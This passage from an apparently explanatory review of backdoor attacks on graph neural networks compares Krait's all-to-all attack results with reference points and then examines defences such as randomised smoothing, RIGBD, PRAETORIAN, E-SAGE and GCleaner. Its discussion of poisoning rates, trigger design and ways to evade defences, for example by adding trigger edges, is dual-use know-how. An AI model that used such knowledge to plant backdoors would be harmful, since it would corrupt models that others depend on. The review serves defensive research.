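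Song and colleagues pre-trained on CiteSeer for the tests on Cora, and on Physics, a network of co-authors, for the tests on CiteSeer and Computers. (Computers is a network of products that Amazon customers often buy together.) They poisoned 2% of the training nodes in each class under attack and tuned for ten epochs, with triggers of ten nodes. The last column shows a baseline that picks nodes at random and leaves out the centroid loss. All figures are success rates averaged over five runs:

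| Dataset | Trigger | One-to-one | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-all, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Invoke | 100% | 100% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Cora | Interact | 62.2% | 100% | 31.8% | 42.4% |
| Cora | Modify | 59.6% | 100% | 31.9% | 42.6% |
| CiteSeer | Invoke | 100% | 100% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| CiteSeer | Interact | 31.8% | 99.9% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| CiteSeer | Modify | 43.3% | 100% | 16.1% | 14.2% |
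| Computers | Invoke | 99.5% | 100% | 25.3% | 4.9% |
| Computers | Interact | 31.1% | 99.8% | 18.4% | 5.7% |
| Computers | Modify | 38.1% | 99.6% | 17.8% | 6.1% |

The all-to-one attack nearly always succeeds. The baseline also succeeds 98 to 100% of the time with Interact and Modify, but only 17 to 74% of the time with Invoke, so Krait's node selection and centroid loss matter mainly for Invoke.

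In the one-to-one tests, the attacker moves nodes from the smallest class to the largest, and only Invoke works reliably. On Cora, it reached a 100% success rate with two poisoned nodes after two epochs. The trigger itself probably causes most of the misclassification, and it might also fool a model without a backdoor. Song and colleagues don't report testing this.

The all-to-all results are far lower. Song and colleagues write that Interact stands out, with success rates from 6.67% to 31.89%, but their table lists 6.67% for Invoke and 31.89% for Modify. Interact's rates in the table range from 17.29% to 31.78%. Each method is best on one dataset, though Modify leads Interact by only 0.1 points on Cora.

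These rates demonstrate little when compared with the reference points. The table below uses Krait's clean accuracy in the all-to-all tests, averaged over the three trigger methods, and class sizes from *Graph Decipher* (2022). The class sizes are for whole graphs, so the shares among the test nodes may differ slightly.

| Dataset | Ignores the trigger, errors spread evenly | Ignores the trigger, at most | Always the same label, at most | Shifts perfectly, trigger hides nothing | Krait |
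|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2% | 14% | 30% | 86% | 7–32% |
| CiteSeer | 4% | 20% | 21% | 80% | 9–17% |
| Computers | 4% | 38% | 38% | 62% | 18–25% |

On CiteSeer and Computers, every result is below what a model could score by always giving the same label. The baseline attack's rate on Computers is close to the 4% expected from ordinary mistakes, so the attack probably had almost no effect. Krait raises the rate there, which suggests that the model responds to the trigger. But the model could reach 25% by giving one label to two thirds of the triggered nodes, whatever their class.

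On Cora, Krait's best results are within two points of the score for a single label. Only the versions without the centroid loss clearly exceed that score, reaching 42.6% with randomly chosen nodes and 38.7% with nodes chosen by their neighbours' labels. Choosing nodes by their neighbours' labels therefore lowers the result by about 4 points, and adding the centroid loss lowers it by another 7. Random selection also did best when Song and colleagues used a GCN or a GAT instead of the graph transformer from their main experiments.

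Even a 42.6% success rate doesn't show that the model learned a general rule. Cora's two largest classes contain 46% of its nodes, so a model that shifted most of those and failed on the other five classes would score about the same. Success rates for each class would show whether this happened, but Song and colleagues report only the overall rate.

### Is the shared trigger to blame?

Song and colleagues attribute the low success rates to Krait's single universal trigger. They write that image attacks learn a separate trigger for each pair of original and target classes, and cite a later version of *BadNets* as one of two examples. But *BadNets* used the same trigger for all ten digits. The model was meant to output the next digit when the image had a bright pixel in the corner, and it did so for 99.4% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.5%, so shifting each of its clean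 predictions to the next digit would have scored only slightly higher.

A shared trigger therefore can't be the whole explanation. *BadNets* let the attacker retrain every layer of the network, and reported success when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. Krait's attacker has much less data and control. On Cora, 2% of the training nodes is about 27, ranging from two in the smallest class to eight in the largest. The GNN is frozen, so it can't learn new ways of combining the trigger with the original features. Unlike in the three-class proof, the trigger's effect varies, because edges depend on similarity and some steps are non-linear, but the attacker can only adjust what goes into the GNN and what happens to its output. These limits don't prevent all-to-one attacks, which don't depend on the original class.

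Song and colleagues give two further explanations in an appendix on failures. One is that prompt tuning takes too few steps to learn several mappings at once. This is plausible because longer training generally raised the success rate, but they never trained for more than ten epochs.

The other is that the node score doesn't depend on the target class. If a node of class 0 has neighbours mostly in class 5, the score marks it as easy to attack, but the all-to-all rule requires class 1. Song and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs of classes to suit the neighbours. An attacker who wants to keep the rule could instead rank nodes by the share of neighbours in the target class. Either change might recover the 4 points lost on Cora by using the score, but the score can't be the reason that random selection also falls far short of 86%.

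Attack success rates tended to rise when Song and colleagues increased the share of poisoned nodes in each attacked class from 2% to as much as 50%. The one-to-one and all-to-one attacks reached 100% success with less than 5% of these nodes poisoned, but the all-to-all attacks did not. Song and colleagues also tested a black-box version, in which the attacker can't change the victim's loss and poisons 10% of the nodes. In that test, Krait's all-to-all success rate with Invoke on Cora was only 8.8%, compared with 6.7% in the main experiments, though the two set-ups differ in more than the amount of poisoned data.

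In the black-box all-to-all tests, triggers made with a GCN succeeded 30 to 36% of the time, compared with 4 to 9% for triggers made with the victim's own architecture. This contradicts another explanation that Song and colleagues suspect, that success falls when the attacker makes the trigger with a different architecture from the victim's. In the table, random node selection has the best of these results, 35.95%, but Song and colleagues attribute it to Krait in the text. Krait scored 30.25%, which again is close to the score for a single label.

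Larger triggers sometimes lowered the all-to-all success rate too. Song and colleagues suspect that larger triggers contain redundant information. The extra trigger nodes may also make the original class harder to recognise by diluting the information from the nodes around the target. That would lower the maximum success rate of an all-to-all attack without harming an all-to-one attack.

### No later all-to-all result

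Searches of the preprint literature found no later all-to-all result on graphs. Among recent attacks with several targets, *BadImplant* instead ties each trigger to one label, and the attack by Luo and colleagues sends triggered nodes either to one arbitrary label or to one that the attacker chooses.

An attacker who knows each input's class may have little reason to use a shared trigger, because they can make one trigger per label and attach the one for the next label. The model then doesn't have to recognise the original class, which is why EUMC's triggers succeeded 97.4% of the time on Cora, more than the 86% that a perfect shift could reach in Song and colleagues' tests. A shared trigger is mainly useful to an attacker who doesn't know the classes or can only attach one fixed pattern.

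## Which defences stop these attacks?

Filters such as Prune and OD look for particular flaws in a trigger, and attackers have found ways to remove those flaws. Most of the defences below instead measure how a model's predictions change when the defender alters the graph. Some run at prediction time, some during training, and some on a model that someone else has already trained.

### Randomised smoothing

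Randomised smoothing replaces a single prediction with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. Zhang and colleagues adapted a version of it, randomised subsampling, to test against their own random-subgraph attack:

1. List every pair of nodes in the test graph and whether an edge joins them.
2. Keep a random 10% of the pairs as they are, and delete any edges between the others.
3. Recompute the node degrees and classify the thinned graph.
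4. Repeat this for 100 copies and output the most common label.

This is a certified defence, which means that the defender can prove that triggers below a certain size won't change the vote. Suppose the graph has s pairs of nodes, each copy keeps z of them, and the trigger changes R. A copy that keeps none of the changed pairs is the same with or without the trigger, so the trigger can only affect the other copies. If the leading label has a share p of the vote, it keeps its majority as long as

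$$\binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z} \;>\; 1.5 - p$$

The left side is the probability that a copy contains no part of the trigger. A trigger with T nodes changes at most T(T−1)/2 node pairs, and the certified trigger size is the largest T that satisfies the inequality.

With their settings, Zhang and colleagues can certify triggers of at most three nodes, but the default Twitter trigger has 13. They estimate p from the 100 copies and use a lower bound with 99.9% confidence. Even if all the copies agree, the bound is only 0.933, so the left side must exceed 0.567. When each copy keeps 10% of the pairs, the left side is roughly 0.9 to the power R, which is 0.73 for a three-node trigger and 0.53 for a four-node one. With unlimited copies, the maximum would rise only to four nodes.

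Smoothing can help even when the trigger is larger than the certified size. Against the 13-node trigger on Twitter, it lowered the ASR from 82% to 43% and clean accuracy by only 2 points. (Another comparison in the paper gives 35% instead of 43%.) An unpoisoned model gives the target label to 24% of the same triggered graphs, so the backdoor still had some effect after smoothing. When the trigger grew to 30% of the average graph's size, smoothing lowered the ASR by less than a point.

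The defender also has to subsample the graphs during training. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed the predictions of a backdoored model trained only on full graphs, its accuracy was 43% and the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 97%. Keeping more node pairs in each subsampled copy makes the majority vote more accurate but also preserves more of the trigger.

The proof covers changes to edges among a fixed set of nodes, but not triggers that add nodes or that alter features directly, as ABARC by Dong and colleagues does.

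### Dropping edges to find poisoned nodes

In node classification, a trigger often depends on a single edge to the node under attack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, use this to find poisoned nodes in the training data. Their method, RIGBD, works as follows:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included.
2. Delete each edge with a probability of 50%, and record how the prediction for every labelled node changes. Do this 20 times.
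3. Rank the nodes by their total change, and take the label of the top node as the attacker's target.
4. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have a different label. Treat the nodes above them as poisoned.
5. Train a new model that avoids the target label on those nodes.

Step 2 measures the change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In a two-class example, a poisoned node has a 95% probability of the target label with its trigger and 5% without it. Deleting the trigger's edge adds 2.65 to the node's score each time, so ten deletions in 20 rounds add 26.5. A clean node whose probability falls from 95% to 90% in all 20 rounds scores only about 0.33 in total.

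Deleting edges one at a time would also expose a trigger attached by one edge, but it fails when two edges connect the trigger to the node, because one always remains. Random deletion removes both in about five of 20 rounds. To keep the scores of clean nodes low, RIGBD leaves out each node's own features when it tests the predictions. Otherwise those features would gain weight whenever neighbours disappeared, and the predictions of clean nodes would change too.

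The new model in step 5 minimises

$$\sum_{v \in V_s} \log f(v)_{y_t} \;+\; \sum_{v \notin V_s} \ell\left(f(v),\, y_v\right)$$

where V_s is the set of suspected nodes and f(v)_{y_t} the probability of the target label. The first sum pushes that probability down whenever the trigger is present.

On OGB-arxiv, the success rates and clean accuracies were:

| Attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing | RIGBD |
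|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75.3% / 65.8% | 42.7% / 58.5% | 0.01% / 66.5% |
| UGBA | 98.8% / 64.0% | 40.3% / 58.8% | 0.01% / 65.2% |
| DPGBA | 95.6% / 65.7% | 41.2% / 58.4% | 0.00% / 65.2% |

Across six datasets, RIGBD kept every attack's success rate at or below 0.34% and reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 points compared with the undefended model.

RIGBD doesn't need to find every poisoned node. With only two rounds and a 10% deletion rate, it found 17.4% of them, but the attack success rate (ASR) was just 1.86%. Removing the same nodes and training normally left the ASR at around 80%. Removal is also limited because triggers can work on clean models. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger from the training data, the attack still succeeded on 34.7% of test nodes on Cora, compared with 14.3% for a random guess among the seven classes.

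GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all predate RIGBD, so none was built to evade it. An attacker who knew about RIGBD could connect the trigger with more edges. With five edges, a round of random deletion would remove them all only 3% of the time. Losing some of the edges might still change the prediction enough for RIGBD to detect the node, though.

### PRAETORIAN: many trigger nodes or a few strong ones

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (May 2026) presents a defence called PRAETORIAN and tests it against attackers who try to get around it. The defence is based on the idea that a trigger has to overpower the ordinary evidence about a node, either with many nodes that work together or with a few that each have a strong influence. The paper proposes a separate score for each case.

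The first score measures how predictable a node is from its surroundings. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct node features while a random 10% of the nodes have theirs hidden. The defender then hides each node in turn and computes

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\left(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\right)^{3}}$$

where x_i are the real features and x_i′ the reconstructed ones. A cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes score highly because the rest of the trigger follows a pattern that the autoencoder has memorised. OD removes the nodes that its autoencoder reconstructs badly, whereas PRAETORIAN suspects those that its own reconstructs unusually well, so it can catch DPGBA's triggers even though they pass OD.

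The second score measures influence. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features, and checks how much the predictions for its neighbours change:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \left[ \text{KL}(Y_j \,\|\, \bar{Y}_j) + \text{JS}(Y_j \,\|\, \bar{Y}_j) \right]$$

Y_j and Ȳ_j are the predictions for neighbour j before and after, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence. GTA's triggers stand out on this score.

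PRAETORIAN then turns the scores into a list of suspects:

1. Add the two scores with adaptive weights, and pass each node's score along its edges, so that nodes with a trigger attached also score highly.
2. Sort the labelled training nodes and cut the list at the largest gap. If the scores were 9.1, 8.7, 8.5, 2.1 and 1.9, the first three nodes would be suspects.
3. Group the suspects by label, and drop any group with fewer than five nodes.
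4. Search the area around each remaining group for the trigger nodes.
5. Remove all suspected nodes from the clean part of the training data, and train a new model to avoid their false labels, much as RIGBD does.

If the scores don't separate into a low and a high group, PRAETORIAN makes no changes. This protects clean graphs, but it would also leave in place any trigger that keeps the scores from separating.

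The main tests used four attacks (random subgraph, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. PRAETORIAN cut the average attack success rate to 0.55%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.62 points. It identified poisoned victim nodes with 98.5% precision and 94.6% recall, and trigger nodes with 98.6% precision and 91.2% recall.

The adaptive attackers did better, but those who kept clean accuracy normal succeeded at most 18.1% of the time. To exceed 80%, attackers had to add so many trigger nodes that clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points, which a victim would probably notice. An 18% success rate could still be worthwhile for someone with many fake accounts. The people who designed the defence also designed these attacks, so an outside attempt to break it would be a harder test.

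The paper reports worse results for earlier defences. These defences, which include RIGBD, have an average ASR above 20% according to its abstract and at least 35% according to its introduction. Both figures are far above what Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured for RIGBD alone. Part of the difference comes from the other defences, since the experimenters applied OD and a similarity filter only during training, which left test-time triggers in place. The attacks also poisoned fewer nodes on two datasets, 10 instead of 40 on Cora and 40 instead of 160 on PubMed. RIGBD takes its target label from the single highest-ranked node, and a clean node could more easily rank first when only ten are poisoned.

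### Checking the edges behind each prediction

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, leave the training data and the model alone. Their defence examines the edges behind each prediction and deletes any that matter suspiciously much. It scores edges by integrated gradients, an explanation method that raises the weight of every edge gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up the effect of each edge on the prediction along the way. For a node to be classified, the defender:

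1. Collects the surrounding subgraph, and thins it if it has more than 300 edges.
2. Computes a score for every edge.
3. Deletes the edge with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold.
4. Recomputes the scores and repeats, up to a limit of about a quarter of the node's edges.

The threshold falls as the number of neighbours rises, from 0.78 for a node with one neighbour to 0.57 for four and 0.45 for ten, because a single real edge can matter a lot to a node with few neighbours. The repetition is necessary because one strong trigger edge can make the others look unimportant.

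| Dataset | Attack | ASR, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 95.0% → 4.7% | 4.4% → 79.6% |
| Cora | UGBA | 80.1% → 6.1% | 15.1% → 80.0% |
| Pubmed | GTA | 90.0% → 4.5% | 9.1% → 87.1% |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 93.2% → 6.4% | 6.2% → 84.4% |
| Flickr | GTA | 98.6% → 0.5% | 0.7% → 47.4% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 97.6% → 0.1% | 2.0% → 49.5% |

The accuracy column almost certainly shows accuracy on triggered nodes, since a backdoored model with 4% accuracy on ordinary nodes would be useless. E-SAGE lowered the accuracy of clean models by 5.2 points on Cora but did not lower it on Pubmed or Flickr.

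Yuan and colleagues also attached two or three UGBA triggers to the same node and found that the defence still lowered the ASR. But under the deletion limit, a node with three real neighbours and three trigger edges can lose at most two edges, so at least one trigger edge stays. E-SAGE is also slow, taking about 2.4 seconds on OGB-arxiv, apparently for each node.

### Recovering a trigger from a trained model

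A user who downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *No Matter What You Do*, propose GCleaner for this case. It searches the model for something that behaves like the trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. The defender needs a small clean sample, which was 3% of the data in the main experiments.

A working trigger makes a model's outputs for different graphs more similar, and GCleaner's search relies on this. In backdoored models, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the outputs for two graphs from 0.42 to 0.50 without it to 0.79 to 0.91 with it. In a clean model, adding a trigger raised the similarity only from 0.37 to 0.42. GCleaner uses GNNExplainer to find the least important nodes in each clean graph, then trains a generator to replace them with a subgraph that makes the outputs as similar as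 possible.

For the second stage, called unlearning, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on the clean sample and freezes it as a teacher. The original model F then learns to minimise

$$\left\| F(G') - F(G) \right\|^2 + \left\| F(G) - F_{\text{teacher}}(G) \right\|^2$$

where G is a clean graph and G′ the same graph with the recovered trigger. The first term makes the trigger irrelevant, and the second preserves ordinary predictions. A further term compares which nodes the model focuses on with and without the trigger.

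Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested four attacks on graph classifiers: the random subgraph, GTA, the explanation-based attack of Xu, Xue and Picek, and Motif-Backdoor. Each cell gives the average ASR over the four, followed by clean accuracy:

| Dataset | No defence | Randomised smoothing | GCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 85.2% / 68.9% | 29.3% / 65.7% | 1.1% / 67.8% |
| COLLAB | 80.4% / 79.2% | 36.3% / 72.7% | 3.2% / 77.9% |
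| AIDS | 96.9% / 96.9% | 64.9% / 90.4% | 4.9% / 95.4% |
| Fingerprint | 97.8% / 60.9% | 69.1% / 53.7% | 5.5% / 59.8% |

Even with 1% of the data, the attack success rate stayed below 10%. A defender with no sample from the original dataset can use graphs from a different dataset. Cleaning the AIDS models with graphs from NCI1 or COLLAB left attack success rates of 9 to 13%, but accuracy fell to 88 to 93%.

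The recovered trigger needs to have a similar effect to the real one. When the generator replaced random nodes instead of unimportant ones, its triggers caused misclassifications about as often, but unlearning them left attack success rates of 15 to 31% on the AIDS dataset. These triggers were probably patterns that would cause misclassifications even in a model without a backdoor.

An attacker could try to defeat the search by making the representations of triggered graphs differ from one another. In the one test of this, on the AIDS dataset, the attacker couldn't get both a high attack success rate and normal accuracy, because pushing the triggered graphs apart also pushes them away from the target class.

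GCleaner works only on graph classifiers. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) proposes a defence that works for both graph and node classification and also needs only a small clean sample.

### Does the node get its own label back?

A low ASR means that triggered inputs no longer receive the target label, but they may still receive a wrong one. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* criticises earlier defences on this point and argues that a defence should restore the label a triggered node would have had without the attack.

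RIGBD's ASR on PubMed, which has three classes, was at most 0.03%, which is suspiciously low. A model unaffected by the trigger would still give some nodes the target label by mistake, as an 85% accurate classifier does on clean data. RIGBD's model seems to have learned to avoid the target label when a trigger is present. An attacker might exploit this by attaching triggers to nodes that really belong to the target class, so that the model misclassifies them. PRAETORIAN's loss carries the same risk.

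E-SAGE comes closest to measuring recovery. If its accuracy figures refer to triggered nodes, 80% of those on Cora got their correct label back after the defence removed UGBA's edges. GCleaner's loss is also designed for recovery, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy only on clean graphs. GCleaner's result on Bitcoin is hard to interpret, because a model that always predicted the more common label would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of 72%, which is higher than that of any model in the table.

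### Several triggers and several targets

The main tests of RIGBD, E-SAGE, GCleaner and PRAETORIAN use only attacks with one target label. These defences would perform differently against an attack like EUMC, which has a trigger pool for every label.

RIGBD would have the most trouble with an attack that uses many target labels. It goes down a ranked list of nodes and stops when two in a row have a different label from the top node. If the attacker divided the poisoned nodes equally among 40 labels, RIGBD would stop after a single node about 95% of the time, even if every poisoned node ranked above every clean one. The new model would then avoid one label but still learn the other 39 backdoors. Ranking the nodes of each label separately might fix this, but clean nodes would be at the top of some lists, and the defender would need a way to tell them from poisoned ones.

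GCleaner searches for one pattern that makes all outputs alike. If a model has several triggers, GCleaner could find one and leave the rest, so a defender would have to repeat the search until it found nothing more. An all-to-all attack is even harder for GCleaner to handle, because its trigger doesn't make all outputs alike.

E-SAGE only checks whether one edge dominates the prediction, so it makes no assumption about the label. In principle, it should work equally well against one-to-all and all-to-all attacks. But EUMC can link several trigger nodes to its target, which would spread the influence over several edges and use up the deletion limit.

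PRAETORIAN can handle several suspicious labels, as long as each has at least five suspicious nodes. EUMC poisons about 20 nodes per label on OGB-arxiv and 14 on Cora, so PRAETORIAN would need to find only a quarter to a third of them. It is not yet known whether the scores still separate when the triggers differ between labels.

Researchers have mostly tested attacks with several targets against older, simpler defences. Li and colleagues tested EUMC against Prune, Prune+LD and OD, and Khan and colleagues tested BadImplant with three targets against randomised smoothing and fine-pruning. Fine-pruning first retrains the model on clean graphs, here 5 to 10% of the dataset, then removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, because the backdoor may depend on them.

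Neither defence worked. The figures below are approximate, because Khan and colleagues report them as curves:

| Dataset | Smoothing: average ASR | Smoothing: clean accuracy | Fine-pruning: average ASR | Fine-pruning: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | above 90% | 90% → 60% | above 90% | 90% → below 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 80% | halved | above 80% | 52% → 38% |
| ENZYMES | about 80% | 56% → 35% | above 80% | 56% → below 35% |
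| Reddit (both) | about 99% | down by less than 5 points | above 80% | halved |

These rates are far above the 33% maximum for a model that can't tell three triggers apart, so the backdoors survived even after the defences had ruined the models for ordinary use.

*BadImplant* calls both defences certified, but fine-pruning offers no guarantee, and the paper reports no certified trigger size for smoothing. Unlike the smoothing used by Zhang and colleagues, its version adds random noise to the node features and leaves every edge in place, so the trigger subgraph stays whole in all 100 copies. On the Reddit datasets the only feature is a node's degree, and noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 hardly disguises trigger nodes that have about eight edges each. Randomised subsampling would be a more demanding test of BadImplant, because it would delete about 90% of the trigger's edges in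 each copy, including, most of the time, the one edge that joins it to the graph.

None of the main experiments described here tests a defence against a working all-to-all attack. Song and colleagues report that Krait resists noise filters, but its all-to-all success rates were so low even without a defence that filtering could not have lowered them much.
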